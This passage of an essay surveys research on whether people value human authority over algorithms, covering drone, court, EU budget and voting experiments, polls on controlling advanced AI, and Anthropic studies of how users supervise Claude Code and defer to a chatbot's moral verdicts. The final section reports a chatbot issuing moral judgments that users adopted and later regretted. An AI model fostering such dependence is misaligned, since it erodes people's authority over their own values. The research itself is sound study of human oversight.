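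In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference between the two drones in terms of dignity. But 41% thought it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to, and these people were more likely to prefer the pilot. Many people may share the intuition behind the dignity objection without thinking of it as a matter of dignity.

Unclear responsibility had even less measurable influence. Most people in that survey thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable (57%) or morally responsible (55%) for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, but these beliefs did not predict which drone they preferred. In the main experiment, reading that officers would be accountable did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone, and only 8 of 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility unprompted.

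The Danish patients, by contrast, cared far more about having a responsible doctor than about better performance. They had to choose between a responsible doctor and a responsible machine, whereas the drone experiment made officers accountable whichever drone the commander used. That information may have made little difference to people who already assumed that somebody would answer for the strike, and the experiment did not include a version in which nobody would.

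Errors had by far the clearest effect of the three concerns, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers changed the stated error rates directly, while for dignity they could only compare people who already held different views. Jungherr and colleagues also relied on existing views, and found that moral opposition to lethal autonomy did predict lower support for the fully autonomous defense system. The belief that AI benefits society predicted support about four times as strongly. That belief covers AI's effects on things like the economy, so it may reflect a general liking for the technology as well as confidence that it works.

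### Whose decision the machine takes over

The respondents in these studies would not fly the drone themselves, so a desire for personal control cannot easily explain why they wanted a human pilot. They were also not potential targets, who would have the most to gain from greater accuracy and the most to lose from any indignity. Apart from doubts about the machine, their preference for the pilot therefore concerns human authority. Respondents to the military scenario in Bigman and Gray's research were likewise neither decision-makers nor targets, but the scenario gave no error rates for the officer and the computer.

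Good Authority reports that service members and veterans in Carpenter's survey opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. They may not want to give up a decision their profession now makes, but they may also know more about how weapons fail.

The autonomous drone would also leave some authority with humans. A human commander decides whether to attack the camp and which drone to send, and he can go back to human pilots for the next mission. Participants who chose the autonomous drone were letting a program pick the targets within one strike. Their answers do not show whether they would also let it decide when to strike or whether to go to war.

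## Courts and governments run by algorithm

A defendant does not decide her own case, whether a judge or a machine hears it, so any extra value she places on having a human judge comes from valuing human authority rather than her own control. Government also involves collective self-rule, because citizens choose the people who govern them. A machine ruler could take that away, even from people who had little personal influence.

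Courts and governments depend on legitimacy, people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should follow its decisions even when they dislike them. Legal psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. A court or government run by an accurate machine would therefore work badly if people ignored its rulings.

### Human judges and robot judges

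*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans think an algorithm can judge fairly. In the first experiment, 1,710 people read about a man who loses a legal case. In one version, he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived damaged. In another, he is denied bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing died of a heart attack.

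For some participants a human decided the case, and for others an algorithm did. The descriptions presented both as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether he could understand the decision. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. An understandable decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted.

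Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair. A second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail case. The table shows how much each change to the procedure raised or lowered the average rating.

| Change to the procedure | All three cases | Bail only |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
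| John can understand the decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the first experiment, the gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these figures could be due to chance. A clearer increase would have fit Dietvorst and Bartels's finding that people object more to algorithms in morally charged decisions.

The legal scholar Lon Fuller argued that trials are distinctive because each side can present evidence and reasoned arguments. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the algorithm's rating by 0.23 points and the human's by 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. If people thought that a machine could not respond to arguments, they should have seen no point in a hearing before one, and the algorithm's rating should not have risen.

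An algorithm that gave a person both a hearing and an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a human judge who gave neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Human courts often decide without a hearing because hearings are expensive, and machines might provide them cheaply.

However, participants still preferred a human judge who also offered a hearing and an understandable decision. Having a human judge was worth about as much to them as these two improvements together, so the improvements offset the preference for a human without removing it.

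### How much of the gap is doubt

Some of that preference may come from doubts about the algorithm. Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker would be correct, and rated whether it had considered all the facts, whether it had understood John's perspective and whether John had felt able to make his case. In the bail experiment, differences in perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and John's chance to make his case for 2%.

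More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from beliefs about how well the algorithm performs. The study described the algorithm and the human judge in the same words, as able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Many participants evidently doubted this description of the algorithm, so a record they could inspect might reassure them more.

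This breakdown assumes that nothing else influenced both the fairness ratings and the other answers, which Chen and colleagues could not check. A general dislike of robot judges could have lowered them all, as with the ratings of mind in Bigman and Gray's studies. The four beliefs also leave about 30% of the gap unexplained. That remainder could reflect a preference for human authority itself, or a doubt that the researchers did not ask about.

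People still rate an algorithm lower than a human when the two perform identically, at least when they have to judge that performance for themselves. In an experiment on risk assessment, people thought a model's predictions were less fair and harder to understand than a human analyst's, although the predictions were the same. They judged the model especially harshly for biased mistakes.

Explaining how an algorithm works can somewhat reduce people's preference for a human decision-maker. In another experiment, most people preferred a human, but the majority was 11 percentage points smaller among those who had read a short description of the data the algorithm used. A short description of the human's expertise increased the majority by only 3 points.

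### A human with the final say

In some American states, algorithms already recommend criminal sentences and judges make the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using cases about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared when a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority, even if the human barely examined the recommendation. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people viewed joint decisions much like human ones, but rated decisions by AI alone as less fair.

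A careful review by a human judge reassured people no more than a cursory one. This suggests that they wanted a human to hold the authority, whether or not he caught the algorithm's mistakes. They may also have assumed that even a quick look would catch the worst errors, although Sele and Chugunova's participants were poor at catching such errors.

The 2026 experiments raise the worry that a court could make a flawed algorithm acceptable to the public by having a judge sign its decisions without reading them closely. The researchers call this "human-washing".

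Adding a human closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Black liberals may have less faith in human judges and so be less reassured by a judge's involvement. Or they may worry more that the algorithm is biased and not expect the judge to correct it.

### Choosing the algorithm and liking its decisions less

Unlike readers of John Smith's case, the 192 participants in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) had their own earnings at stake, and they could choose who would decide. Nearly all were students. They earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively.

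The researchers then put participants in pairs, showed them what both had earned and asked who should decide whether to redistribute it. They could choose a person with no stake in the outcome, who was told only to be fair, or an algorithm based on a survey of 506 people about what would be fair in each situation. The algorithm copied the survey's proportions. For example, 76% of those surveyed would have let a player keep 100 tokens earned by counting zeros when her partner had earned none, so the algorithm let her keep them 76% of the time. Participants knew that it followed the views of several hundred people, but not exactly how.

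Each participant made this choice six times, with different partners, and participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. If two partners disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. Participants saw the six results only after the last round, then rated on seven-point scales how fair each one was and how happy they were with it. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on both scales, after adjustment for how much each participant had gained or lost.

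Most people chose the algorithm and then thought less of its decisions. These results are compatible because people chose based on their expectations, before they had seen any of the decisions they rated.

Some of what they got made little sense. The algorithm decided separately about each kind of token, so it could split what a player had earned by effort and let her partner keep everything he had won in a coin toss. No common idea of fairness recommends that. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions followed no single principle, compared with 3% of the humans' decisions. Such decisions scored 1.38 points lower for fairness, whoever made them. On average, this cost the algorithm a further

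(0.13 − 0.03) × 1.38 ≈ 0.14 points,

in addition to the quarter of a point. A better algorithm could avoid that loss by applying one principle throughout.

The quarter of a point is harder to explain, because it remains when the human and the algorithm treat the participant equally well. People may give a human credit for meaning to be fair. The human's advantage nearly disappeared when participants lost tokens overall, perhaps because they gave a person credit for a good result but not for a bad one, though the evidence for this pattern is weak. Similarly, participants in an experiment on punishment thought human and algorithmic penalties were about equally fair, except when a human chose a lighter penalty, which they considered fairer.

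A strongly dissatisfied minority could also have produced the average. If 64 people in 100 gave both kinds of decision the same rating, and the other 36 rated human decisions 0.7 points higher, the average would favor humans by 0.25 points. In that case, people should have given higher ratings when they got the decision-maker they had chosen, but they did not.

The algorithm's lower fairness ratings are also less certain than the majority preference for it. Chugunova and Luhan ran a second analysis that included participants who had not been able to choose between the human and the algorithm, and the human's advantage in fairness fell to 0.12 points, which could be due to chance.

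The choices measure the value of human authority better than the ratings do, because money depended on them. They give no sign that participants placed extra value on having a human decide, at least with this human and these sums. But the algorithm represented the views of hundreds of people and the human represented only his own, so participants who chose the algorithm may have trusted a crowd more than a single stranger. Risk-averse participants were no more likely to choose the algorithm, however, so fear of getting an eccentric individual was probably not the main reason.

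### Distrust of the people in charge

People may also choose an algorithm because they expect a human to be biased. To test this, Chugunova and Luhan first asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred, since people tend to favor those who share even a trivial taste. Some pairs then learned which painting the human decision-maker had picked. Participants chose the algorithm 65% of the time when the decision-maker shared only their partner's taste, 63% when he shared only their own, and 63% when pairs weren't told his choice. Fairness ratings were about a third of a point lower when pairs knew his choice, so participants did notice the possibility of bias, but it did not affect how often they chose the algorithm.

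People seem to turn to machines when they have a stronger reason to fear a human decision-maker than a difference in taste. They did so in the experiments on scarce resources after a reminder of human bias. In the punishment experiment, people who had broken a rule preferred an algorithm to set the penalty when the offense was serious and the penalty uncertain. Chugunova and Luhan also cite work by Dargnies and colleagues, who found that people liked an algorithm more when it had no information about anyone's gender. An algorithm's appeal to people who fear discrimination therefore depends on what information they think it has about them.

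Support for algorithmic rule can thus come from distrust of humans, just as opposition can come from distrust of machines. Suppose a citizen thinks that politicians decide well 40 times in 100 and that an algorithm would do so 60 times. She would give up as many as 10 good decisions in 100 to have politicians in charge, but here she would have to give up 20, so she supports the algorithm. If the politicians improved and decided well 55 times, she would want them back, because she would give up only 5. A pollster who knew her first estimates and her support for the algorithm could infer only that her premium for human rule was below 20.

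Polls about government by AI are difficult to interpret. A 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, a research center at IE University in Spain, found that 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favor of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. These supporters may have admired AI or been fed up with their politicians. A better question would also offer another replacement for politicians, such as a panel of unelected experts. Anyone who liked the experts as much as the AI would mainly be rejecting the politicians.

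### An EU budget with and without politicians

The European Union is a good place to look for support for algorithmic decisions that comes from distrust of government, because critics have long complained that EU citizens have too little influence over it. In April 2019, researchers in Germany asked 572 volunteers to read about how the EU sets its annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of planned spending. One group read that politicians had decided on the budget, as they do now, another that an AI system had decided on it alone, and a third that the AI had proposed it and politicians had passed it.

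Participants then rated the legitimacy of the process on several scales from 1 to 5. The table compares their average ratings with those of the group whose budget came from politicians alone.

| | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| The process can achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
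| I accept and agree with the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

All the differences for the AI alone are statistically significant. For the joint process, only the first is.

People rated the politicians' process only 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens take part, but they thought the AI would give them even less say. Their unhappiness with the existing system evidently did not make them welcome an AI replacement.

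The largest loss for the AI alone was in participation, which better budgeting would not restore. Participants also doubted that the AI would do as well at reaching goals such as protecting the environment, even though they were told it would use all available data to deliver the best results. So doubt about the machine is part of the explanation here too.

People thought the joint process gave citizens less say than the existing one, but they found it about as fair and accepted the budget just as readily. This suggests that they did not place a high value on citizens' influence for its own sake. It seems to have been enough for them that politicians made the final decision, much as it was enough for participants in the court experiments that a judge did.

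The politicians were human but also had some link to voters, so this experiment cannot separate human authority from collective self-rule. It would have needed another version in which an unelected administrator set the budget, like the foreign-appointed governor in the example of the town. The volunteers were also better educated than most Germans (59% had a university-level education), and people in other countries may think differently.

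### When people choose their own rules

Self-rule might matter because it affects how people behave. Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they have written the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But communities that govern themselves may differ in other ways. Perhaps their members took part in making the rules because they were more cooperative from the start.

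Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to deal with this problem, which economists call selection. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round, a player met one other member of her group, and both chose whether to cooperate. After ten rounds, the groups voted on whether to fine players for defecting (refusing to cooperate) against someone who cooperated. The table shows how many points a player earned in each situation.

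| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| She defects, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| She defects, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always pays more. With it, cooperating pays slightly more if the other player cooperates too, but it remains risky. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating pays more on average only when

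50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 30/32, or about 94%. The fine therefore works well only among people who are nearly certain of one another.

Every player voted, and 53% wanted the fine. The computer then chose at random whether to count a group's votes. If it did not count them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether the vote or the computer had decided on the fine, but not how the others had voted.

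In the next round, 72% of players cooperated in groups that had voted the fine in, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it. This comparison still has selection bias, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who favor it, and those people cooperate more. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared players who had voted the same way.

| How the player had voted | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
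|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

All the players in the top row wanted the fine and got it. Because the computer ignored votes at random, players whose votes counted were no more cooperative by nature than the others. The difference of 24 percentage points therefore comes from whether the group's vote or the computer imposed the fine.

Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that had voted for the fine than in groups that had voted it down. The researchers attributed about 4 of those points to the larger share of supporters in the groups that voted for it, and another 36 to the effect the fine would have had if it had been imposed. They attributed the remaining 14 or so to the players having chosen the fine themselves.

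### Whether self-rule matters apart from its results

The experiment shows that the same rule can work better when the people who live under it have chosen it. It does not show that people value self-rule for its own sake, because the benefit it measured was greater cooperation, which is a practical result. An AI government that picked exactly the rules its citizens would have voted for might still get less cooperation from them. A comparison with an elected government should count that loss as part of the AI government's performance.

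Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that learning what the other players wanted did not explain the effect of voting. That information could have mattered, because a player who learns that her group has voted for the fine can expect more of its members to cooperate, and under this fine she needs to be almost sure that they will.

A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, reanalyzed the 2010 data with a different statistical method and again found a benefit from voting. It found none in a new experiment in which people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If choosing a rule generally made people more willing to act on it, voting should have made a difference there too. The benefit may be limited to situations where people have to rely on one another, as they do when they share water or pay taxes.

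Chugunova and Luhan also found no sign that people value having a say for its own sake. Participants who were given no choice between the human and the algorithm were about as satisfied with the decisions as those who were given one, and thought them about as fair. However, one person's choice within a pair is very different from a community's vote.

The computer in the 2010 experiment differed from an AI ruler because it imposed the fine at random, with no claim to know what was good for the players and no record of governing well or badly. People might cooperate more under a machine that had chosen good rules for years, or less under one that overruled them because it calculated that another rule was better for them. The experiment also had no comparison in which a human imposed the fine. If a human who ignored the votes would have reduced cooperation just as much, the loss comes from the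 lack of self-rule, not from the use of a machine.

A community could also vote to put an algorithm in charge. Its members would have chosen the algorithm but not its rules, which might still keep some of the benefit of a vote, at least while members could vote the algorithm out. Researchers could test this by letting groups vote on whether the group itself, an appointed person or an algorithm should set the fine. As in the 2010 experiment, a computer would ignore some of the votes at random, so that researchers could compare groups that chose the algorithm with similar groups that had it forced on them.

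## Opinion polls on control of advanced AI, and what users hand over

Most experiments on human authority concern one decision at a time, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or a ruling on bail. Polls cover AI more broadly and often use large representative samples, so they can show how common it is to want human control. However, pollsters seldom specify how well the AI performs or what they mean by control. Records of how people use AI show what they actually let it do, though only for people who have chosen to use it.

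### What people mean by wanting more control

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about their control over the use of AI in their lives (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024, and only 17% were comfortable with the amount they had. Yet 73% would let AI help them at least a little with daily activities.

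These answers are compatible. A woman who asks a chatbot to plan her meals may still object when her insurer uses AI to assess her claim without asking her. Giving her the choice would satisfy her, even if she then chose the AI. Pew's question is therefore about people's own control, and they can want more of it without minding whether a human or a machine makes a particular decision. The same is true of a June 2026 Pew survey, in which 63% of Americans wanted more say over whether their healthcare providers use AI.

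In 2024 Pew also asked 1,013 AI experts its question about control, and whether AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. The table, based on Pew Research Center's *Science and Internet Topline* (2025), compares their answers with those of 5,410 American adults.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 24% | 76% |
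| I will one day trust AI with important decisions | 13% | 51% |
| I will never trust AI with important decisions | 63% | 33% |
| I want more control over AI in my life | 55% | 57% |
| I am comfortable with the control I have | 19% | 38% |
| I am not sure how I feel about my control | 26% | 4% |

The experts were about four times as likely as the public to expect to trust AI with important decisions, but just as likely to want more control over it. If people wanted control only because they distrusted AI, far fewer experts should have wanted it. However, a quarter of the public had no opinion on control. Among people with an opinion, 74% of the public (55 / (55 + 19)) and 60% of the experts (57 / (57 + 38)) wanted more. Confidence in AI seems to go with a weaker wish for control, but most experts still wanted more of it.

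The 63% of the public who said they would never trust AI with important decisions may expect it never to be good enough, or they may intend to refuse however good it becomes. Another question in the same survey offers a hint. Pew asked how AI would compare with people whose job is to make medical diagnoses, and 26% said it would do better. Only 13% expected ever to trust AI with important decisions, so at least 13% of adults (26 − 13) thought AI would do better at diagnosis but did not say they would ever trust it with important decisions. Some of them may value a human decision-maker. Others may think AI is worse at other important decisions, or see a diagnosis as information for a decision rather than the decision itself.

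The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organizations, surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in November 2024 about eight uses of AI. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the researchers asked about specific uses because opinions vary by use. The opinions of Pew's respondents did too. Three quarters thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about as many thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

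The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of British respondents would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% in 2023. Regulation gives some people, the lawmakers, control over others, the companies that build and use AI. The poll doesn't show whether people want regulation because it would make AI safer, because it would give them somebody to complain to, or because they think elected governments should decide how companies use AI.

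### Safety and authority in the same question

In polls about more powerful AI, control is often a matter of safety. The AIMS survey (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023. The nonprofit Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, reports that 63% of Americans in 2023 supported banning AI smarter than humans. Only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of its current and future versions. People who expect the creators to lose control have reason enough to want a ban, even if they would accept decisions from a machine that worked as intended.

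The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, meaning systems that far outperform the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

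That figure combines two groups. About 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would accept it under the right conditions. Better technology could meet the second group's objection, but the phrase "safe and controllable" is too ambiguous to show what they want. Someone who wants to be able to switch the AI off because it might become dangerous would choose the same answer as someone who wants humans to keep the power to overrule it even if it never makes a serious mistake. Even the 30% may include people who would welcome superhuman AI if they thought anyone could make it safe.

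A question in the same poll about particular reasons not to develop superhuman AI came closer to separating these concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also shows how people's ratings of those reasons varied with their knowledge of what current AI can do.

| Good reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
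| It could cause human extinction | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| It could become impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| It could replace human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |

Between 61% and 66% of respondents endorsed each of the six reasons on the full list, and people who knew more about AI found all six more persuasive. Many respondents probably formed a general view of superhuman AI and then endorsed or rejected every reason accordingly, so the similar percentages are not good evidence that Americans dread losing their decisions as much as they dread extinction. In March 2026, CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found a similar pattern among 2,500 adults. People who would not want AI to manage their money or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using it for analysis.

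Asking people to choose between reasons would reveal more than asking them to rate each one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026) reports the results of one such choice, in which voters leaned toward worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. To measure how much people value human authority, a pollster would need to offer a different pair, such as a safe AI that makes better decisions and human leaders who make worse ones.

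The Future of Life Institute's poll was also part of a campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that the institute released it with an open letter calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and that the description shown to respondents mentioned both the promised benefits and critics' warnings of "extreme risks". The letter separates safety from consent better than the poll's main question does. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories want a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition would apply even if every scientist agreed that the technology was safe, so it expresses a wish for collective self-rule. A pollster could ask people who accept the scientists' verdict whether they would still insist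 on public consent.

Governments also call for human control, but their statements are evidence of what governments want, not of what the public prefers.

### Who decides when the machine is better

Other polls ask more directly who should make a decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would not want AI involved at all.

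Doubts about AI's judgment could explain most of this preference for human control. In Pew's 2024 survey, 49% of adults thought AI would do worse than people at deciding who gets parole, and only 10% thought it would do better. For hiring, the figures were 51% and 11%. People who expect AI to make worse decisions may want a human in charge even if they don't value human authority for its own sake.

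In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults to suppose that an AI tool was "proven" to be more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% would want to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took the result as a sign of how little people trust AI.

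But someone who accepts that the AI is more accurate could still want both, because a doctor may notice some of the cancers that the AI misses. The question did not say whether the doctor would catch any of them. The 14% who wanted only a human are harder to explain by accuracy, because they turned down even the AI's advice. They must have disbelieved the proof, expected the advice to mislead the doctor, or highly valued a human reading.

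The question also leaves out what should happen when the doctor and the AI disagree. None of these polls asks who should have the final say when respondents accept that the machine makes better decisions. Quinnipiac described a better machine but did not ask about the final say. The Rutgers researchers did ask about it, but without telling respondents that the machine was better.

A poll could combine the two. Respondents might read that an AI has decided parole cases for ten years, that its decisions have been better than judges' by standards the respondents themselves chose, and that judges who overruled it were wrong 70% of the time. The pollster would then ask whose decision should stand when the AI and a judge disagree, and whether respondents believed the description. Those who believed it and still chose the judge would be valuing human authority apart from the quality of its decisions,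 and varying the 70% figure would help show how much they value it.

The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026) describes a poll by researchers at Johns Hopkins University in which more than 73% of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. People with the most positive views of AI also wanted this right, so dislike of the technology cannot fully explain the demand. However, the person who answers the phone at a benefits office may have no power to change the decision. People who want the right may be looking for help or a fair hearing, and they might use it only on the rare occasions when the machine fails them.

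### More use without more trust

Americans use AI much more than they used to, but they don't view it much more favorably. The Rutgers researchers found that the share who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in their latest survey. Quinnipiac University found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time barely changed, at 21%. Gallup reports that attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

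Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". A student who uses a chatbot to find sources can still check each one and trust the chatbot no more than before. People can also use AI every day and, without contradiction, oppose letting it decide who gets parole. To learn whether people give up more authority as they gain experience, researchers need to know how closely users supervise the AI and when they step in.

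### How programmers supervise an AI agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of that information. Anthropic studied its own users and used its own model, Claude, to classify much of what they did. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

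Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

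This fits the idea that doubt fades with experience. The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users cared mainly about performance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Only 7% of the time did users interrupt because they wanted to take the next step themselves.

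But convenience can produce the same behavior. A user who wants to save time should check an action when

p × L + v > t,

where p is her estimate of the chance that the action contains a mistake she would catch, L is the time the mistake would cost her, t is the time the check takes, and v is the value, also in time, that she places on approving the action herself.

Suppose a mistake sets her back ten minutes and a check takes 15 seconds. As a new user she thinks one action in 20 contains a mistake, so each check saves her 600 / 20 = 30 seconds on average, and she checks. After some months she trusts the agent more and thinks the rate is one in 100. A check now saves only 6 seconds, and if she stops checking, v must be less than 15 − 6 = 9 seconds. Suppose instead that she still expects a mistake in one action in 20, but has become so busy that interrupting her other work to check sets her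 back 40 seconds. She will stop checking if v is below 10 seconds, although she trusts the agent no more than before.

Anthropic's data on other agents show why convenience may matter. Anthropic saw apparent human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. It suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may choose harder tasks.

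Part of the change among Claude Code users may come from who keeps using it. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always let the agent approve its own actions. If 10 of them stay long enough to become experienced, along with 15 of the other 80, the share who work this way rises from 20% to 40% (10 of 25) without anyone changing their habits. Some users may also have wanted automatic approval from the start and needed time to find the setting. Following the same people over time would help rule out these explanations.

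Even if trust did grow, the programmers gave up little authority. They chose the task, could stop the agent at any time and could usually test or undo its work. Across the other agents that Anthropic studied, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Because the programmers could take back control, the study doesn't show what people would want in return for giving up a decision permanently. It also doesn't compare the agent with a human assistant. Programmers might check a new colleague's code just as closely and relax at the same rate, in which case their caution would not be specific to machines.

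Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because that could slow the work without making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is also consistent with the forecasting experiment in which people who could adjust a model's estimates changed the good ones as readily as the bad ones.

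### Asking a chatbot for a moral verdict

Tests can show whether software works, but no such test can show a person whether to leave her husband, and the answer depends on what she values. In a YouGov survey of 1,099 American citizens (2026), 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

*Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so this is another study of the company's own users, and Claude again classified the conversations. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe falsehoods, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because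 a single conversation seldom reveals what a person values or what she did afterward.

Users who regularly asked the chatbot to judge right and wrong, for example whether they were good people, counted as moderate cases, and those who trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance counted as severe. Other users handed over actions, asking what to write to a partner and apparently sending the reply word for word. Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind, compared with less than 1% of the far more common conversations about software.

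The users usually played an active part. In the conversations where the chatbot passed moral judgment, nearly all had asked it to, and they rarely challenged its answer. Users also seemed to like these kinds of exchanges. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for both value judgments and actions.

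Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, some people want less authority over their own lives, much as about a quarter of the participants in one laboratory game would pay to avoid making a choice. But the ratings could also reflect that people like a chatbot that agrees with them. A woman who has already decided to leave her husband may ask whether she is right because she wants support for her decision. She would then have made the decision herself, and her thumbs-up would show that she liked the agreement.

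Users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they showed signs of having adopted judgments or taken actions that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent messages that the chatbot wrote and then complained that the words did not sound like them. This suggests that approval at the time can be a poor guide to what people want on reflection. However, the low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. People who acted on the advice and were pleased with the outcome would not have been included.

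The ratings also don't show what users would have thought of a different answer. A company could find out by randomly assigning its chatbot to either give a verdict or help users work out their own view, then asking them a month later which they were glad to have had. Having human advisers do the same two things would show whether people defer more readily to a machine than to a person.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the personal topics where it was most common. The rise could reflect growing trust, a change in who rates conversations, or a change in how willing people are to discuss their troubles with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

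People can stop asking a chatbot for verdicts whenever they like, so this delegation is also revocable, at least formally. For a small number of users, it may be harder to revoke in practice. Some told the chatbot that they could not make decisions without it, asked what to do before almost every action, and worried about losing access. They still have the right to decide for themselves but may no longer feel able to use it.
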